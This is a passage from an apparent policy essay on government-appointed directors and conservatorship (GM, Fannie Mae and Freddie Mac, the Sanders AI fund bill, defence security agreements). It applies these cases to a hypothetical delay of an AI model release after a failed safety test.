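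There is no good evidence that these directors were worse than others. The old GM's board had failed to catch the defect for years before the rescue, and five of its members stayed on as Treasury nominees. The boards of Blue Bell and Boeing, which no government had appointed, faced similar accusations over the safety of their ice cream and aircraft. A fair test would compare GM's board with those of other carmakers that had hidden defects at the time, but the ignition-switch investigations covered only GM.

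### Why the court let the directors off

GM's shareholders sued to make the directors repay the company for its losses. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock dismissed the case in June 2015. The directors could be held liable for failing to monitor safety only if they had made no attempt to set up a reporting system, or had knowingly ignored signs that it was failing. GM had a system, and the shareholders complained that it should have had a better one. Glasscock accepted that the directors might have been negligent, but GM's charter protected them from paying damages for that. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld his decision in 2016 (*In Re General Motors Company*).

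A similar suit might get further now. Three years after the GM ruling, the same court let the Blue Bell suit go ahead, partly because Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee. GM's board had no vehicle safety committee either, though its directors could still cite their quality reviews and risk presentations.

The directors could have ordered an earlier recall with little legal difficulty. The fund's payments came to about $229 for each of the 2.6 million recalled cars. Even if a recall in 2010 had prevented only half of those payments, it would have saved about $114 a car, before counting fines, lawsuits and damage to GM's name. The new company still had this incentive after the bankruptcy, because it was liable for people injured after July 2009 in cars the old one had built. So a timely recall would probably have benefited shareholders as well as drivers. The directors faced little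 of the conflict of duties that makes the release decision hard, and they failed to act because they did not know there was a decision to make.

The remedy was fairly simple. In June 2014 GM's board created a separate committee for operating risk, and the company set up a procedure for employees to report safety concerns quickly. A rescuer could ask an AI developer for both before handing over any money. It would also need to specify which events the developer must report to its board, such as every failed safety test and every credible report of serious harm, even if they had cost the company little so far.

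### Whether the owner went easy on its own company

The government that owned GM also regulated the safety of its cars. A recall would have lowered the value of the Treasury's shares, so critics suspected that NHTSA had been lenient with the company. In March 2014 Peter Flaherty of the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative watchdog group, asked Congress to examine whether ownership had influenced the response to the defect, according to Roll Call's *Critics of GM Bailout Wonder Whether Government Ownership Hindered Response* (2014). Sean McAlinden, an industry economist, had predicted in August 2009 that ownership would lead to policies favouring GM and Chrysler (Diem, 2009: *Analyst Predicts U.S. Policy Makers Will Favor GM, Chrysler*).

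The regulator's decisions mattered a great deal because, although carmakers start almost all recalls themselves, NHTSA can push them by opening an investigation. It opens about a hundred a year, and around half lead to a recall or other action by the manufacturer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Policy Issues in the General Motors Vehicle Recall*.

The timing suggests that government ownership was not the main explanation. NHTSA looked at airbag failures in the Cobalt in 2007, when the government owned no GM shares, and again in 2010, when it owned most of them. Both times it decided not to open a formal investigation. The agency said that it lacked the data for one and that GM had failed to tell it about the defect. Staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee concluded that NHTSA had had ample information as early as 2007. The agency had commissioned three crash investigations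 without noticing what they had in common. If the committee's staff were right, NHTSA missed the defect well before it had any reason to protect the Treasury's investment.

NHTSA's failure has other explanations. A 2015 inspector general's report, presented to the Senate Commerce Committee, found that the people who screened complaints often lacked training and that the agency did not always record why it had declined to investigate. Overby (2014) reported for National Public Radio on officials who moved between the agency and the car industry. Lou Lombardo, a former NHTSA researcher, told him that the remaining staff "dare not step on those big toes". These weaknesses would have affected how the agency treated any large carmaker.

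NHTSA also challenged GM while the government held its shares. In October 2011 GM's managers learned that the agency was close to concluding that the company should have recalled 384,000 Saturn Ions over a steering problem. In July 2013 an NHTSA official wrote to GM that it seemed "slow to communicate, slow to act", and gave six examples. These challenges rule out a general policy of leaving GM alone, but they do not prove that ownership had no influence on the Cobalt decision in 2010.

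Critics also pointed to Toyota, which recalled millions of cars in 2009 and 2010 after reports that they accelerated without warning. Reason's *The General Motors Scandal May Be Worse Than You Think* doubted that the administration had looked as hard at GM as it had at Toyota. It also asked whether officials had checked the government's own safety records before investing. But NHTSA's handling of Toyota drew the opposite criticism too. A Brookings commentary cited press reports that the agency had closed an earlier investigation while complaints continued to arrive. The two cases also differed in publicity and in what the companies had told the regulator, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of ownership.

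Researchers have had little data on whether government ownership of GM made NHTSA more lenient towards the company. For *Unveiling Regulatory Operations*, Damavandi and Astvansh (2024) collected records of the agency's defect investigations by hand because little was known about why it opened or closed them. Their data set is descriptive and does not test for favouritism, but it could be used to do so. A researcher could compare investigations per thousand complaints for GM and for Ford, which the government did not own, before July 2009, during the Treasury's ownership and after December 2013. If ownership made NHTSA more lenient, GM's rate should have fallen relative to Ford's during that period and then recovered. Toyota would be a poor comparison because, if the agency treated it unusually harshly, ordinary treatment of GM would look lenient. The test would still be limited by small numbers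 and by the effect of news coverage on complaints.

A government that owned 60% of an AI developer would face the same conflict in the release decision. If its regulator ordered the three-month delay, the government would lose $0.42 billion as a shareholder. Separating the regulator from the officials who manage the shares is a sensible response, but it had a drawback at GM. In 2010, NHTSA's staff were examining airbag failures in the Cobalt while directors nominated by the Treasury sat on GM's board. The shareholders who sued alleged that the board had no process for learning about the agency's inquiries. A regulator could stay independent and still keep directors informed by sending its safety concerns to the full board of every developer it oversees, whether or not the government owns shares.

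## Replacing the duty to shareholders: Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Presidents chose directors of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac long before either company needed a rescue. Congress created Fannie Mae in 1938 and Freddie Mac in 1970 to make mortgages easier to get. They buy home loans from banks, which frees the banks to lend again, and bundle the loans into securities for investors. Fannie became a shareholder-owned company in 1968 and Freddie in 1989, but both kept their public purpose. Before the 2008 crisis, their mortgage portfolios were worth $5 trillion, nearly half of the American market, according to *Perry Capital LLC v. Mnuchin* (2017), a ruling on their rescue by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court.

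### Five seats out of eighteen

Each company's federal charter provided for a board of 18 directors. Shareholders elected 13, and the president appointed the other five to one-year terms. Fannie Mae's appointees had to include people from home building, mortgage lending and real estate, and someone with a record of representing consumers or housing the poor. The president could remove an appointee only for good cause, not merely for a vote the White House disliked.

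The charters gave the government-appointed directors no special duty to the public. They owed the company and its shareholders the same duties of care and loyalty as the other 13 directors. Even when they voted together, they needed five more votes for a majority.

Freddie Mac admitted in 2003 that it had misstated its earnings by billions of dollars, and its regulator found serious accounting problems at Fannie Mae the following year. Neither the presidential appointees nor the directors elected by shareholders had prevented either scandal. Officials in the George W. Bush administration concluded that the appointed seats achieved little. A one-year term gave appointees little time to understand a complicated business, and they had the same legal duty as the other directors. The appointments also encouraged investors to think that the government backed the companies. Bush stopped filling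 the seats in 2004.

Presidents had given some of the seats to political allies. Better appointees might therefore have done more, but they would have faced the same legal limits. Congress abolished the seats in 2008. The charter now provides for 13 directors, or another number that the companies' regulator chooses, according to Fannie Mae's *Board of Directors*.

### How the 2008 statute works

President Bush signed the Housing and Economic Recovery Act on July 30, 2008. It created a new regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), to make sure the companies operated safely and in the public interest. It also allowed the agency's director to place either company in conservatorship to reorganise it, rehabilitate it or wind it up. FHFA's *Conservatorship* notes that both boards consented when the director placed the companies in conservatorship on September 6.

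From then on, FHFA could run the business, sell assets without anyone's consent and cancel some contracts. It also held the shareholders' powers, so they could no longer elect a board.

The statute also changed whose interests counted by letting the conservator take any authorised action that it determines is in the best interests of the company "or the Agency". A similar law for failed banks mentions depositors, but the 2008 statute mentions neither shareholders nor creditors. The D.C. Circuit concluded that Congress had deliberately allowed FHFA to serve its own governmental interests, which may include those of taxpayers. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court agreed that FHFA could act in a way that was not best for the company if doing so benefited the agency and, through it, the public.

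Finally, the statute forbids courts to "restrain or affect" what FHFA does as conservator. A shareholder who thinks a decision is foolish cannot ask a judge to stop it, as long as FHFA acts within its powers.

The money came from the Treasury, which the statute allowed to buy the companies' shares until the end of 2009. The Treasury promised each company up to $100 billion, and later more. In return, it received preferred stock with a 10% dividend and the right to buy 79.9% of each company's common stock.

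### Directors who owe shareholders nothing

The companies still have boards, but only because FHFA wants them. It replaced both chairmen in September 2008. National Mortgage News' *New GSE chairmen appointed* identifies their replacements as Philip Laskawy at Fannie Mae and John Koskinen, a restructuring specialist and former White House budget official, at Freddie Mac. FHFA then returned some powers to the boards but kept the right to direct how they used them and to require its approval.

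Under Fannie Mae's code of conduct for directors, they serve on behalf of the conservator and "have no duties to any person or entity except to the Conservator". They need not consider the interests of the company, its shareholders, its lenders or the investors who hold its mortgage securities, unless the conservator tells them to. Fannie Mae warns investors in its annual report for 2025 that the directors owe their duties of care and loyalty solely to FHFA.

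This removes the conflict that government-appointed directors faced at AIG and GM. Suppose an AI developer were in this kind of conservatorship, and the conservator ordered the three-month delay in the release decision. The directors could carry out the order even though it would cost shareholders a net $0.7 billion. A director who tried to block it for the shareholders' sake would be disloyal. An appointee also wouldn't need to win over four colleagues, because the conservator could overrule the whole board.

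But the directors would owe their loyalty to the conservator rather than to the people an accident might harm. If the conservator ordered an immediate launch, they would have no duty to the company or the public that they could cite in refusing. An ordinary director can at least object that a reckless launch would endanger the company.

### The profit sweep

FHFA's most disputed decision as conservator concerned the dividend that the two companies owed the Treasury. By June 2012 they had drawn $187.5 billion from the Treasury, so the dividend was about $19 billion a year. They often could not pay all of it and borrowed the rest from the Treasury. If they had earned $10 billion in a year, for example, they would have had to borrow about $9 billion, which would have raised the next year's dividend by $0.9 billion.

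On August 17, 2012, FHFA and the Treasury replaced the 10% dividend with a formula. Every quarter, each company would pay the Treasury whatever net worth it had above a $3 billion buffer, which would shrink to zero by 2018. If it had nothing above the buffer, it would pay nothing. This "net worth sweep" ended the circular borrowing, but it meant that other shareholders could not expect a dividend however well the companies did.

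The companies then became very profitable. They paid the Treasury $130 billion in 2013, nearly seven times what the old dividend would have required. In 2015 they paid $15.8 billion, slightly less than under the old terms. By the end of 2022 the sweep had cost them $151.2 billion more than the fixed dividend would have, according to the D.C. Circuit's 2026 opinion in *Fairholme Funds, Inc. v. Federal Housing Finance Agency* (FindLaw). They have since stopped paying in cash, but their profits still increase the amount the Treasury must receive before other shareholders get anything.

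Officials had a plausible public reason for the change, since nobody could be sure in 2012 that the companies would recover. But two weeks before the announcement, the Treasury and FHFA received a report showing that the companies' latest quarterly profits exceeded the dividend. They responded with what the court called a "renewed push" for the sweep. In *Brief of Patrick J. Collins, et al*, Flores, Cooper and colleagues argued to the Supreme Court on behalf of shareholders that the agreement had nationalised two private companies.

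The sweep put a public goal, raising money for the Treasury, ahead of shareholders, but it probably made the companies less safe. A mortgage guarantor's capital protects the public much as a bank's does, and the sweep prevented the companies from building it up. FHFA's acting director at the time later testified that they would have been better off keeping some of their earnings, either to reinvest or as protection in another downturn. The Treasury's promise of further support partly made up for the missing capital, but at taxpayers' risk. A conservator free to disregard shareholders can therefore still neglect safety if another public goal seems more urgent.

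### Which shareholder claims survived

Shareholders challenged the sweep in several courts. In *Perry Capital*, investment funds asked the court to cancel it. The majority refused, because renegotiating dividends and securing access to capital are ordinary parts of a conservator's work. The statute lists many things that FHFA "may" do, and nothing in it requires the agency to build up capital for shareholders. The majority added that the earlier agreements, which the funds had not challenged, already barred the companies from paying other dividends without the Treasury's consent.

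In her dissent, Judge Janice Rogers Brown read the statute's references to restoring the company to a "sound and solvent condition" and preserving its assets as limits on a conservator's powers. She thought FHFA had stayed within those limits until 2012, when the sweep exceeded them. She warned that the majority's reading left courts no meaningful way to review the agency's conduct.

Brown's approach would have protected investors much better. It would also have left a conservator with something like the ordinary director's problem, since an official who must preserve the company's assets cannot easily give up $0.7 billion to protect outsiders. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in February 2018 (Congressional Research Service, *Fannie & Freddie Investors Turn to Congress*, 2018).

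Three years later, in *Collins*, the Supreme Court considered a similar challenge from other shareholders and also found the claim under the 2008 statute barred. The Court held that the sweep was within FHFA's powers because the agency could reasonably have concluded that it served the public. The shareholders did win a separate constitutional argument. KUOW's *Supreme Court Grants A Reprieve To Agency That Runs Fannie, Freddie* explains that the president, who had needed a good reason under the statute to remove FHFA's director, could now do so more easily.

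Shareholders succeeded with one kind of claim, that FHFA had broken a promise of good faith by eliminating any chance of a dividend. American contract law generally implies such a promise, which bars a party with discretion from using that discretion arbitrarily or unreasonably to deprive the other of what both expected from the bargain. A jury failed to agree in 2022, but a second jury found for the shareholders in August 2023 and awarded $612.4 million. Interest raised the total to $812 million.

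FHFA appealed. Its lawyer argued in April 2026 that the agency could act in its own interest rather than put shareholders first (Foretek, 2026, *FHFA Says High Court Ruling Dooms Shareholder Verdict*). The D.C. Circuit upheld the judgment on July 24. It held that damages do not "restrain" a conservator, because FHFA can pay them and keep its policy. It also said that a decision can be a reasonable way to serve the public, and so within FHFA's powers, but still defeat what shareholders could reasonably expect from their contract.

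| Shareholders' claim | Result |
|---|---|
| FHFA exceeded its powers under the 2008 statute | Barred in *Perry Capital* (2017) and *Collins* (2021) |
| FHFA and the Treasury breached fiduciary duties | Rejected in *Perry Capital* |
| The president must be free to dismiss FHFA's director | Succeeded in *Collins*, but left the sweep in place |
| The government took property without compensation | Rejected by the Federal Circuit in August 2025, as Orrick's *Federal appellate sides with Fannie and Freddie in shareholder suit* (2025) reports |
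| FHFA broke the implied promise of good faith | Succeeded; $812 million judgment upheld in 2026 |

The law firm KTMC, which represented shareholders in the last case, says it brought the only successful claim against the sweep. Before interest, the jury awarded about 0.4% of the extra money the Treasury had received by the end of 2022. The trial judge had let shareholders claim only for the $1.6 billion fall in the value of their shares on the day of the announcement, not for the dividends they might have received. The appeals court also refused to let one group seek $48 billion on other grounds.

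Shareholders of a company in conservatorship therefore cannot stop a decision that serves the public at their expense, though they may be able to win compensation for it. This arrangement could work well for safety. In the release decision, private investors with 40% of the shares would lose $0.28 billion from the delay. Even if a court made the conservator compensate them in full, the cost would be small compared with the $7.5 billion benefit to outsiders.

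A conservator could also reduce the risk of liability by warning investors clearly. FHFA lost partly because the sweep was unprecedented, and the court in *Fairholme* observed that anyone buying new shares today could no longer claim to be surprised by one. FHFA's broad discretion did not help it either, because the court thought that the more discretion a party had, the more it needed an implied duty to use that discretion fairly. Abboud, in *D.C. Circuit Review*, a commentary on the court's recent decisions, remarked that Congress had surely meant this breadth to eliminate friction, but that it had caused friction instead. A statute that expressly allowed a conservator to delay an AI model after a failed safety test would be safer for the government than one that directed the conservator to act in the agency's best interests.

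### The regulator takes the chair

For more than 16 years, FHFA's directors supervised the two boards without joining them. Bill Pulte, a private equity businessman and President Trump's choice to lead the agency, joined both within days of taking office. On March 17, 2025, he removed eight directors from Fannie Mae's board and six from Freddie Mac's. The Real Deal's *Trump-appointed FHFA director overhauls Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac boards* (2025) reported that he added four new members to each, including himself, and became chairman of both. Bisnow called this a departure from the practice of earlier FHFA directors. The agency's general counsel also joined Fannie Mae's board.

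Pulte's chairmanships may also have been illegal. Under 12 U.S.C. § 4512, FHFA's director may not "hold any office, position, or employment" in a company the agency regulates, and a company's chairman holds an office in the ordinary sense of the word. Pulte's defenders can argue that the chairmanships give him no new powers because FHFA already holds all the powers of both boards, but the clause makes no exception for conservatorship. The limits on judicial review would make it hard for anyone to get a court to remove him.

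The arrangement also put one person at the head of two companies that are supposed to compete. *‘Very problematic’ disclosure of ‘confidential competitive’ data between Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac* (Slodysko, November 2025) reported that sensitive information had passed between them. An ordinary director of two competitors would have a duty to each company to protect its secrets, but a director who owes nothing to either company has no such duty unless the conservator imposes it.

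In August 2026 the administration dismissed a dozen Fannie Mae officials. One official attributed some of the job losses to the growing abilities of AI (National Mortgage News, *Trump administration dismisses a dozen officials from Fannie Mae*, 2026). In November, David Shafer, a former chairman of Georgia's Republican Party, joined Fannie Mae's board. Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, objected to his appointment and said that Pulte had made himself chairman unlawfully. She also accused Pulte of shutting down the agency's internal watchdog to escape investigation (House Financial Services Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Maxine Waters Demands Answers Over FHFA’s Mismanagement*, 2026). Waters is a political opponent, and her account of his motives is an allegation, but a conservator with this much power needs an independent watchdog whoever holds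 the office.

Meanwhile the administration was considering a sale of shares to the public. Pulte said it wanted to extract value from the companies for taxpayers. Critics quoted in GBH's *Privatizing Fannie Mae is risky* (2026) feared that ending the conservatorships could raise mortgage rates and bring large profits to some of the president's supporters. In June 2026 Trump also made Pulte acting director of national intelligence. *Pulte's new intelligence role clouds FHFA agenda* (Volkova, 2026) reported concern in the mortgage industry that the second job could endanger a sale. Trump told reporters there was no rush, according to KRDO. *How the push to privatization fell apart at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* (Pascus, 2026) reported that the push had fallen apart by mid-November.

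Investors have reason to hesitate to buy shares in a company whose directors owe them no duty. Fannie Mae can operate without new shareholders because it earns steady fees and has Treasury backing, but an AI developer that was losing money and needed more computing power every year would need new investment. Many of its staff would probably hold shares as part of their pay, and if a conservator made those shares worthless, the people who understood the models might leave. The state would have to fund the company's growth or accept that the company would fall behind.

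### Whoever holds the office

Directors who answer only to a conservator will follow whoever holds that office, and the office's policy can change, as it did well before Pulte. In July 2012 FHFA's acting director, Edward DeMarco, refused to let the companies forgive part of struggling homeowners' debt, although Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner had urged him to allow it. In 2016 DeMarco's successor, Melvin Watt, allowed limited forgiveness, even though neither the best-interests clause nor the directors' duty to obey had changed.

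The agency's aims have shifted again. For 2025, FHFA had listed two priorities for the companies, safe operation and fair access to affordable housing. Waters says that Pulte has since ended the agency's minority homeownership initiative. People who disliked the earlier policy may welcome the change, but a safety policy for AI that depended on one official's views would be just as easy to reverse. A new conservator could release a model on the first day that the previous one had held back for months.

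Defenders of conservatorship can reply that it at least makes someone accountable. At AIG, the New York Fed, the Treasury, three trustees and the board shared responsibility, and each could blame another. In a conservatorship, one publicly known official decides. The Heritage Foundation's *Federal Court Hands Trump a Win, Brings Rogue Agency Under Tighter Control* criticized Congress for originally making FHFA's director too independent, with a five-year term, protection from dismissal and funding from the companies rather than Congress. Since *Collins*, the president has been able to dismiss the director at will, so voters can hold the president responsible for how the director runs the companies.

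The reply is right about who would take the blame, but the blame would come late, because presidential elections are four years apart and the release decision concerns three months. Much of the public might not learn that a conservator had overruled a safety team until something went wrong. Accountability to the president also helps only if the president wants caution, since a president who didn't could use the same chain of command to speed up a launch.

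Protection from dismissal would make sudden reversals less likely, but after *Collins* Congress probably cannot restore it for a single official who runs an agency. Congress could instead require the conservator to publish its reasons for releasing a model against the advice of its safety staff, and to give an outside inspector access to the test results. These requirements would not stop a determined conservator, but they would let Congress and the public object before the release.

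### Whether an AI developer could enter conservatorship

Existing law would not let the government put an AI developer into conservatorship. FHFA can take over only the companies it regulates, which are Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Federal Home Loan Banks. The FDIC can act as conservator for insured banks. Since 2010 it can also take over other large financial companies in a crisis, but only to liquidate them, and a company that earns its money by selling access to AI models does not qualify. The president could not simply seize a developer either. In 1952 the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills because Congress had not authorised it.

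The nearest substitute is bankruptcy, in which a court can replace a company's managers with a trustee if it finds fraud, dishonesty or gross mismanagement. A Justice Department official selects the trustee. But the trustee must protect the value of the estate, mainly for creditors. A trustee could justify the delay if an accident threatened that value, as the directors of an insolvent company could, but not merely because the delay would protect outsiders.

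A rescuer could try to create a conservatorship by contract, making its money conditional on a charter amendment that transferred the board's powers to a public agency. Delaware law allows such an amendment, but whoever receives the directors' powers also takes on their duties. The agency would then face the same conflict between safety and shareholders as the directors it had replaced, unless federal law overrode the state's rules, as it did for the New York Fed.

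So Congress would have to pass a new statute, and copying the 2008 one would be a mistake because its bar on court orders is very broad. The D.C. Circuit relied on earlier cases about nearly identical wording in the law for failed banks. In one of them, preservationists tried to stop the FDIC from selling a building in breach of a federal historic preservation law, and the court held that it could not intervene. If an AI conservatorship had the same protection, a judge might be unable to stop the conservator from releasing a model in breach of a safety law. Congress could avoid this by barring shareholders' attempts to block a precaution while leaving courts free to enforce safety requirements.

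Congress would also have to decide what would trigger a takeover. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were close to default, and their regulator already had staff who knew the business. If the state could take over an AI developer only when it was insolvent, it could not take over a solvent company with a dangerous model. If danger alone were enough, officials would need an agreed way to measure it, and shareholders would have a stronger argument that the state was taking valuable property. Investors in Fannie and Freddie had bought into companies that Congress created and had long allowed a regulator to place in conservatorship. Investors in today's AI developers had no such warning, so Congress might have to compensate them.

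## Directors told by law to put public goals first

A conservator can disregard a company's shareholders, but existing law allows one only at certain financial institutions. In June 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), which would give the government half of every large American AI company, whether or not the company was in trouble. The directors chosen by the government could put public goals ahead of profit.

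### Half of every large AI company

The bill describes the transfer as a tax that companies pay in shares. The tax applies to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Each would issue new shares until the government held half of every class. A company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100, according to *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique by the centre-right think tank American Action Forum. An investor who had owned 10% would then own 5%.

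The rule would apply again whenever the company issued more shares, including shares given to employees. If it sold $10 billion of new shares to investors, it would have to give the government another $10 billion worth for free. The government would bear half of that cost through its existing shares, and the existing private shareholders would bear the other $5 billion. This would be a heavy burden for a developer that needs new money every year, and such developers are also the most likely to need a rescue.

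A fund would hold the shares, and seven commissioners would run it. The president would nominate them from lists submitted by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party. They could not own AI shares or have worked for an AI company in the previous two years. Sanders's summary of the bill, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes one seat as requiring "AI safety expertise". The bill requires only experience in developing, deploying or governing AI systems, so someone whose career was in launching AI products could qualify.

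The number of directors the fund could elect is uncertain. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders promised the government equal representation on each board, but the bill requires the commission to win as many seats as its votes allow. In most board elections the candidates with the most votes win, and many private shareholders don't vote. A fund that cast all of its 50% could therefore win every seat at a company with scattered shareholders. If the private half voted together, the election would be tied, and a Delaware court could appoint a custodian to deal with the deadlock. The fund also couldn't dismiss its own directors between elections without other shareholders' support, because removing a director normally takes more than half the votes.

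### The proper-purpose clause

The bill calls the fund's directors "representatives" and requires them to advance five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Pursuing these goals would be a "proper purpose" for a representative, even if it cost the company or its other shareholders money. This clause would override the company's charter and state company law, including the duty of a public benefit corporation's directors to balance different interests. Nobody could sue a representative for advancing the goals, or challenge a board decision made under the clause because it advanced them.

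In the release decision, a representative could acknowledge in the minutes that waiting would cost shareholders a net $0.7 billion, split equally between the fund and the private shareholders, and still vote to wait. Under ordinary company law, those minutes could be used to show that the director had acted in bad faith, but under S. 4825 they would show that the director had done what the statute required.

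Representatives could still be sued on other grounds, for example for leaking secrets to a rival or voting without reading the test results. It is less clear whether the immunity covers the other directors. The American Action Forum reads it as covering any director who agrees with the representatives. That is probably right, since the bill protects the board's decision as a whole, but the proper-purpose language mentions only representatives. If a representative needed one more vote, another director might withhold it for fear of being sued.

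The bill doesn't rank the five goals. A representative who wanted to launch at once could argue that the revenue would protect jobs and keep the company solvent. That representative would have the same immunity as one who voted to wait. Solvency would matter most at a rescued developer, where losing $1 billion in sales might threaten the company's survival. The bill also gives no one the right to sue a representative for neglecting public safety. Representatives are free to put safety first, but only the commission can insist on it.

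### Money for households and a ban on bailouts

The bill bars the commission from using the fund's money to help an insolvent AI company or to stop one from failing. The ban covers only the fund, so the Treasury and the Federal Reserve would keep whatever rescue powers they already have, and they would have a new reason to use them.

That reason is the payment the fund is supposed to make to households. According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, the fund would be worth about $7 trillion and could begin by paying out 5% a year, or more than $1,000 for each American. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from the companies' dividends, but admitted that many AI firms are not profitable (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). Five percent of $7 trillion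 is $350 billion, and because private shareholders would receive the same dividends on their half, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total.

Commissioners who asked for a costly delay would therefore be asking voters to accept smaller cheques. A single three-month delay would hardly matter, since it would cost the fund $0.35 billion, or about a dollar per person. A general policy of caution that halved the companies' profits would be much harder to defend to voters.

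### Sanders's case and the objections to it

Sanders argues that AI companies built their models on humanity's books, art, code and conversations, mostly without permission, so the public should own part of the result and have a say in how companies use it. He wants the government to be able to block decisions that would hurt people, such as ones that cause widespread job losses, and to slow AI down. His argument about ownership supports giving the public money, but it doesn't by itself show that board seats are the best way to make AI safer.

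The American Action Forum objects that the government would use its directors to advance political agendas. It expects AI companies to seek favours in return, such as regulations that keep out new competitors, and it expects customers to choose suppliers based on their standing with the White House. It also fears that the other directors would change their votes to avoid retaliation. These worries are reasonable, although Intel's experience suggests that a government can intimidate a board without having a director on it.

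The think tank overstates its objection about competition when it says that common ownership of rival firms is generally illegal. Large index funds legally own shares in most competitors. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, which the think tank cites, bars the same person from serving on the boards of two competing companies. The commission could choose different people for each board, but they would all have the same instructions. S. 4825 forbids the commission from coordinating how rival companies compete, but the American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this.

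The ban on coordination could be a problem for safety. Suppose $0.8 billion of the $1 billion in sales lost by waiting would go to rivals who launched first. If the rivals had to wait as well, the delay would cost the company only $0.2 billion and save it an expected $0.3 billion. Its shareholders would gain from waiting, and no director would need immunity. But asking every developer to hold back its models at the same time might count as coordinating their competitive conduct. A regulator that imposed the same test on all of them would avoid this problem.

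The bill went to committee the day Sanders introduced it, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). Roll Call considered it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse if it has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

The Congressional Research Service noted in August that companies or their shareholders might challenge the constitutionality of S. 4825 if a later Congress passed it, but did not name the grounds. The obvious one is the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property that it takes. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court applied this to raisins that growers had to hand over to the government. Supporters of the bill could reply that it imposes a tax, and that Congress has broad power to tax. But a tax that a company cannot pay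 in cash, and that gives the government votes and board seats, looks much like the requirement to hand over raisins. If courts required compensation, the government could hardly pay $7 trillion.

Congress could keep the proper-purpose clause without the tax by attaching it to shares the government buys in a rescue. Investors who had voted to accept the money on those terms would have much less reason to complain.

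### Directors who already answer to the state on security

Some owners already agree to have directors with duties to the government. A foreign-owned company that wants classified American defence work must first satisfy the Pentagon that its parent cannot access the secrets or interfere with the contracts. Federal industrial security rules allow several ways of doing this, most of which require government-approved directors on the board.

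Under a proxy agreement, the foreign parent hands its votes to a few proxy holders, who also sit on the company's board. They are American citizens with security clearances and no previous ties to the parent. They run the company largely without the parent, though it can keep a say over a few matters, such as a merger or the sale of the business. Under a special security agreement, the parent keeps some of its own directors, but independent "outside directors" must outnumber them. BAE Systems, Inc., the American subsidiary of a British arms manufacturer, operates under this kind of agreement. Under both kinds of agreement, a permanent board committee oversees the protection of classified information.

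The company pays these directors, and they look after both its business and its secrets. These duties rarely conflict for long. A company that breaks the agreement can lose its clearance and then its contracts, so protecting the secrets is good for the owner too. The directors also know what they have to enforce, because the written agreement specifies who may see what.

The arrangement at U.S. Steel is more political. The government approved the company's purchase by the Japanese steelmaker Nippon Steel in 2025 on condition that the government receive a "golden share", which carries special powers but almost no financial value. The share lets the president appoint one independent director and veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters or shifting production abroad. The director has one vote and the usual duties under company law. The vetoes matter more than the director's seat.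 In September 2025 the company dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, after the administration objected.

| | Who chooses the director | Whom or what the director serves | Who can remove the director | How the owners consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy holder or outside director | The company proposes, the Pentagon's security agency approves | The company and its owner, within the security agreement | The owner, but the agency must approve a replacement | The parent signs the agreement to get classified work |
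| U.S. Steel's independent director | The president | The company and its owner | The president | Nippon Steel accepted the terms in order to buy the company |
| Representative under S. 4825 | The commission | The five goals | Shareholders with a majority, which the fund alone lacks | They don't; the statute imposes it |

Nippon Steel owns all of U.S. Steel's ordinary shares, and a foreign parent usually owns all of its American defence contractor. Because there are no other shareholders to protect, the owner's agreement removes most of the legal conflict. A listed AI developer has thousands of shareholders, so a rescuer would have to put the terms to a vote, or write them into the charter before new investors bought in.

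For a rescued developer, the security agreement is the better model. The state could require outside directors, approved by an agency, to enforce a written safety plan, and make public money or computing power depend on following it. The directors could defend delaying a release to shareholders if breaking the plan would cost the company more than waiting, as with the higher dividend suggested earlier for early releases. But someone has to write the plan in advance, and tests of AI models change much faster than the rules for handling secret documents.

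The government's position at Intel is almost the opposite, because it has shares but no seat on the board. It acquired the shares at $20.47 each, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. By June 2026 they had roughly quadrupled in price, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*, which would mean a paper gain of about $27 billion on an $8.9 billion investment. An owner in that position can lose a lot from bad news and has no director of its own to hear it early. The Pentagon has no such stake in the contractors whose directors it approves, so it has less reason to care whether a precaution costs them money.

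### Would the state want caution?

The safety argument for government-appointed directors assumes that the government would use them to make companies more careful. The 2026 talks about government stakes offer little support for this assumption, because they were mostly about money. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first raised the idea of a government stake with President Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS. By July 2026 OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of its shares through a fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from the state's oil wealth. CTV News carried a report that OpenAI wanted other leading developers to do the same.

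A 5% stake in OpenAI was worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion. Published accounts of the talks mention no board seats for the government. Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

In the NOTUS report, Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge raised the concern, as critics had with GM, that a government might be too lenient with a company it partly owns. A rule that cut OpenAI's value by 10% would cost the government $4.3 billion if it owned 5% of the company, and $42.6 billion if it owned half. Sanders's plan would therefore give the state far more power over safety than Altman's, but also a much stronger financial reason not to use it.

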